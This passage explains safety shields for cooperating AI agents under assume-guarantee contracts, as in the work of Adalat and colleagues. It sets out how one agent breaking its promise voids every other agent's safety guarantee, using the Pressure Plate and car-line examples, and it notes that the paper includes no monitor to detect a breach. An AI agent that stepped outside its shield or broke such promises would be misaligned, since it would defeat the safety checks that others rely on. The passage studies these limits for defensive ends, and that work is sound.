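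In the smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. Without promises, each agent's shield must assume the other might choose 1, so it permits only 0. Suppose the team gets the highest reward when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1's shield can also permit 1, which makes that outcome possible.

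With the promise, the shields can allow more actions because they no longer guard against agent 2's mistakes. Under the cautious shields, agent 2 could break its rule and choose 1 without causing harm, since agent 1 would be choosing 0. Under the contract, the same mistake is unsafe whenever agent 1 has chosen 1.

If agents rely on each other's promises to prove their own safety, the reasoning could be circular and prove nothing, so Adalat and colleagues check the whole contract at once. They compute the largest set of states in which no promise is broken, every agent has at least one permitted action, and every combination of permitted actions keeps the system in the set. If the system starts in this set and every agent always chooses a permitted action, all the promises hold, and together they imply the overall safety rule.

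This theorem gives less protection after a breach than the ordered version. In the line of cars, a car that leaves its shield doesn't affect the guarantees of the cars behind it, but in a contract, one forbidden action by any agent removes the condition that every agent's guarantee depends on.

In principle, testing the current state can restore the guarantee, because each step of the proof requires only that the current state is in the set and that the next actions are permitted. But here the state includes a record of each promise. Once an agent breaks an "always" promise, the record of that promise stays in a bad state until the episode ends and everything restarts, unlike a gap between two cars, which can recover. For example, if agent 2 chooses 1 while agent 1 happens to choose 0, the outcome is safe, but agent 2 has broken "always 0". The state is then outside the set, where the paper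 doesn't define the shield.

Agent 1 may not notice the breach. Each agent works out its permitted actions from its own observations, and the method's guarantee that this works holds only while all agents follow the contract. After a breach, an agent could keep using a list of actions meant for a state the group has already left, and the paper includes no monitor to detect this.

### Switching to another contract

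Designers might be able to recover by switching contracts. Adalat and colleagues prepare a library of contracts checked in advance, and a learning algorithm picks the one with the highest reward. They prove that switching is safe between episodes, when every agent restarts from a state the new contract covers.

A switch during an episode would need more:

- The current physical state, with the new promises recorded as unbroken, must lie in the new contract's safe set.
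- The new contract must not rely on the agent that has just broken its promise.
- All the agents that comply must switch at the same step, which requires communication that the method otherwise avoids while the agents are acting.
- The overall safety rule must not depend on the past. "The gap is always positive" is suitable, but after a fresh start the software could no longer enforce "a valve that has leaked must never be opened again".

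All six environments in the paper have safety rules of the form "always", so the last condition wouldn't be an obstacle there, but the number of contracts might be. The search found 390 safe contracts among 4,097 candidates in a cooperative game about collecting food, 22 among 12,001 in a version of the line of cars, and one among two in a game called Pressure Plate.

Pressure Plate is an example of what can be lost when an agent breaks a promise. Two agents, the holders, stand on plates that keep doors open while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. In the contract, the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, and the runner promises to keep its way back. Without the holders' promises, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways, because a holder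 might walk away.

If a holder leaves while the runner is still in front of both doors, the runner is safe. It can see that the door has closed, and its shield could switch to the cautious rule and keep it there, although it might then never reach the goal. If the holder leaves when the runner is beyond the door, the runner loses its way back and cannot reopen it. If the holder returns to its plate, the physical state is safe again, but the agents have already broken the rule.

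Where the shields permitted a comparison, agents with contracts earned more than those with cautious separate shields and approached the rewards of agents under central control. These results only cover rewards while every agent is under its shield, so they don't show how a group copes when one agent leaves. The simulations by Brorholt and colleagues have the same limitation.

*VACS* (2026), which applies shields to groups of agents that reason in text, also builds each shield on the assumption that the other agents respect theirs. It does specify that a shield abstains, instead of forcing an unsafe replacement, when a checking program approves none of the available actions. Doing nothing for a while is usually safe for an agent that writes text, but not for a car 11 m behind a braking leader. In Pressure Plate, the runner gains nothing by waiting behind a closed door unless the holder comes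 back.
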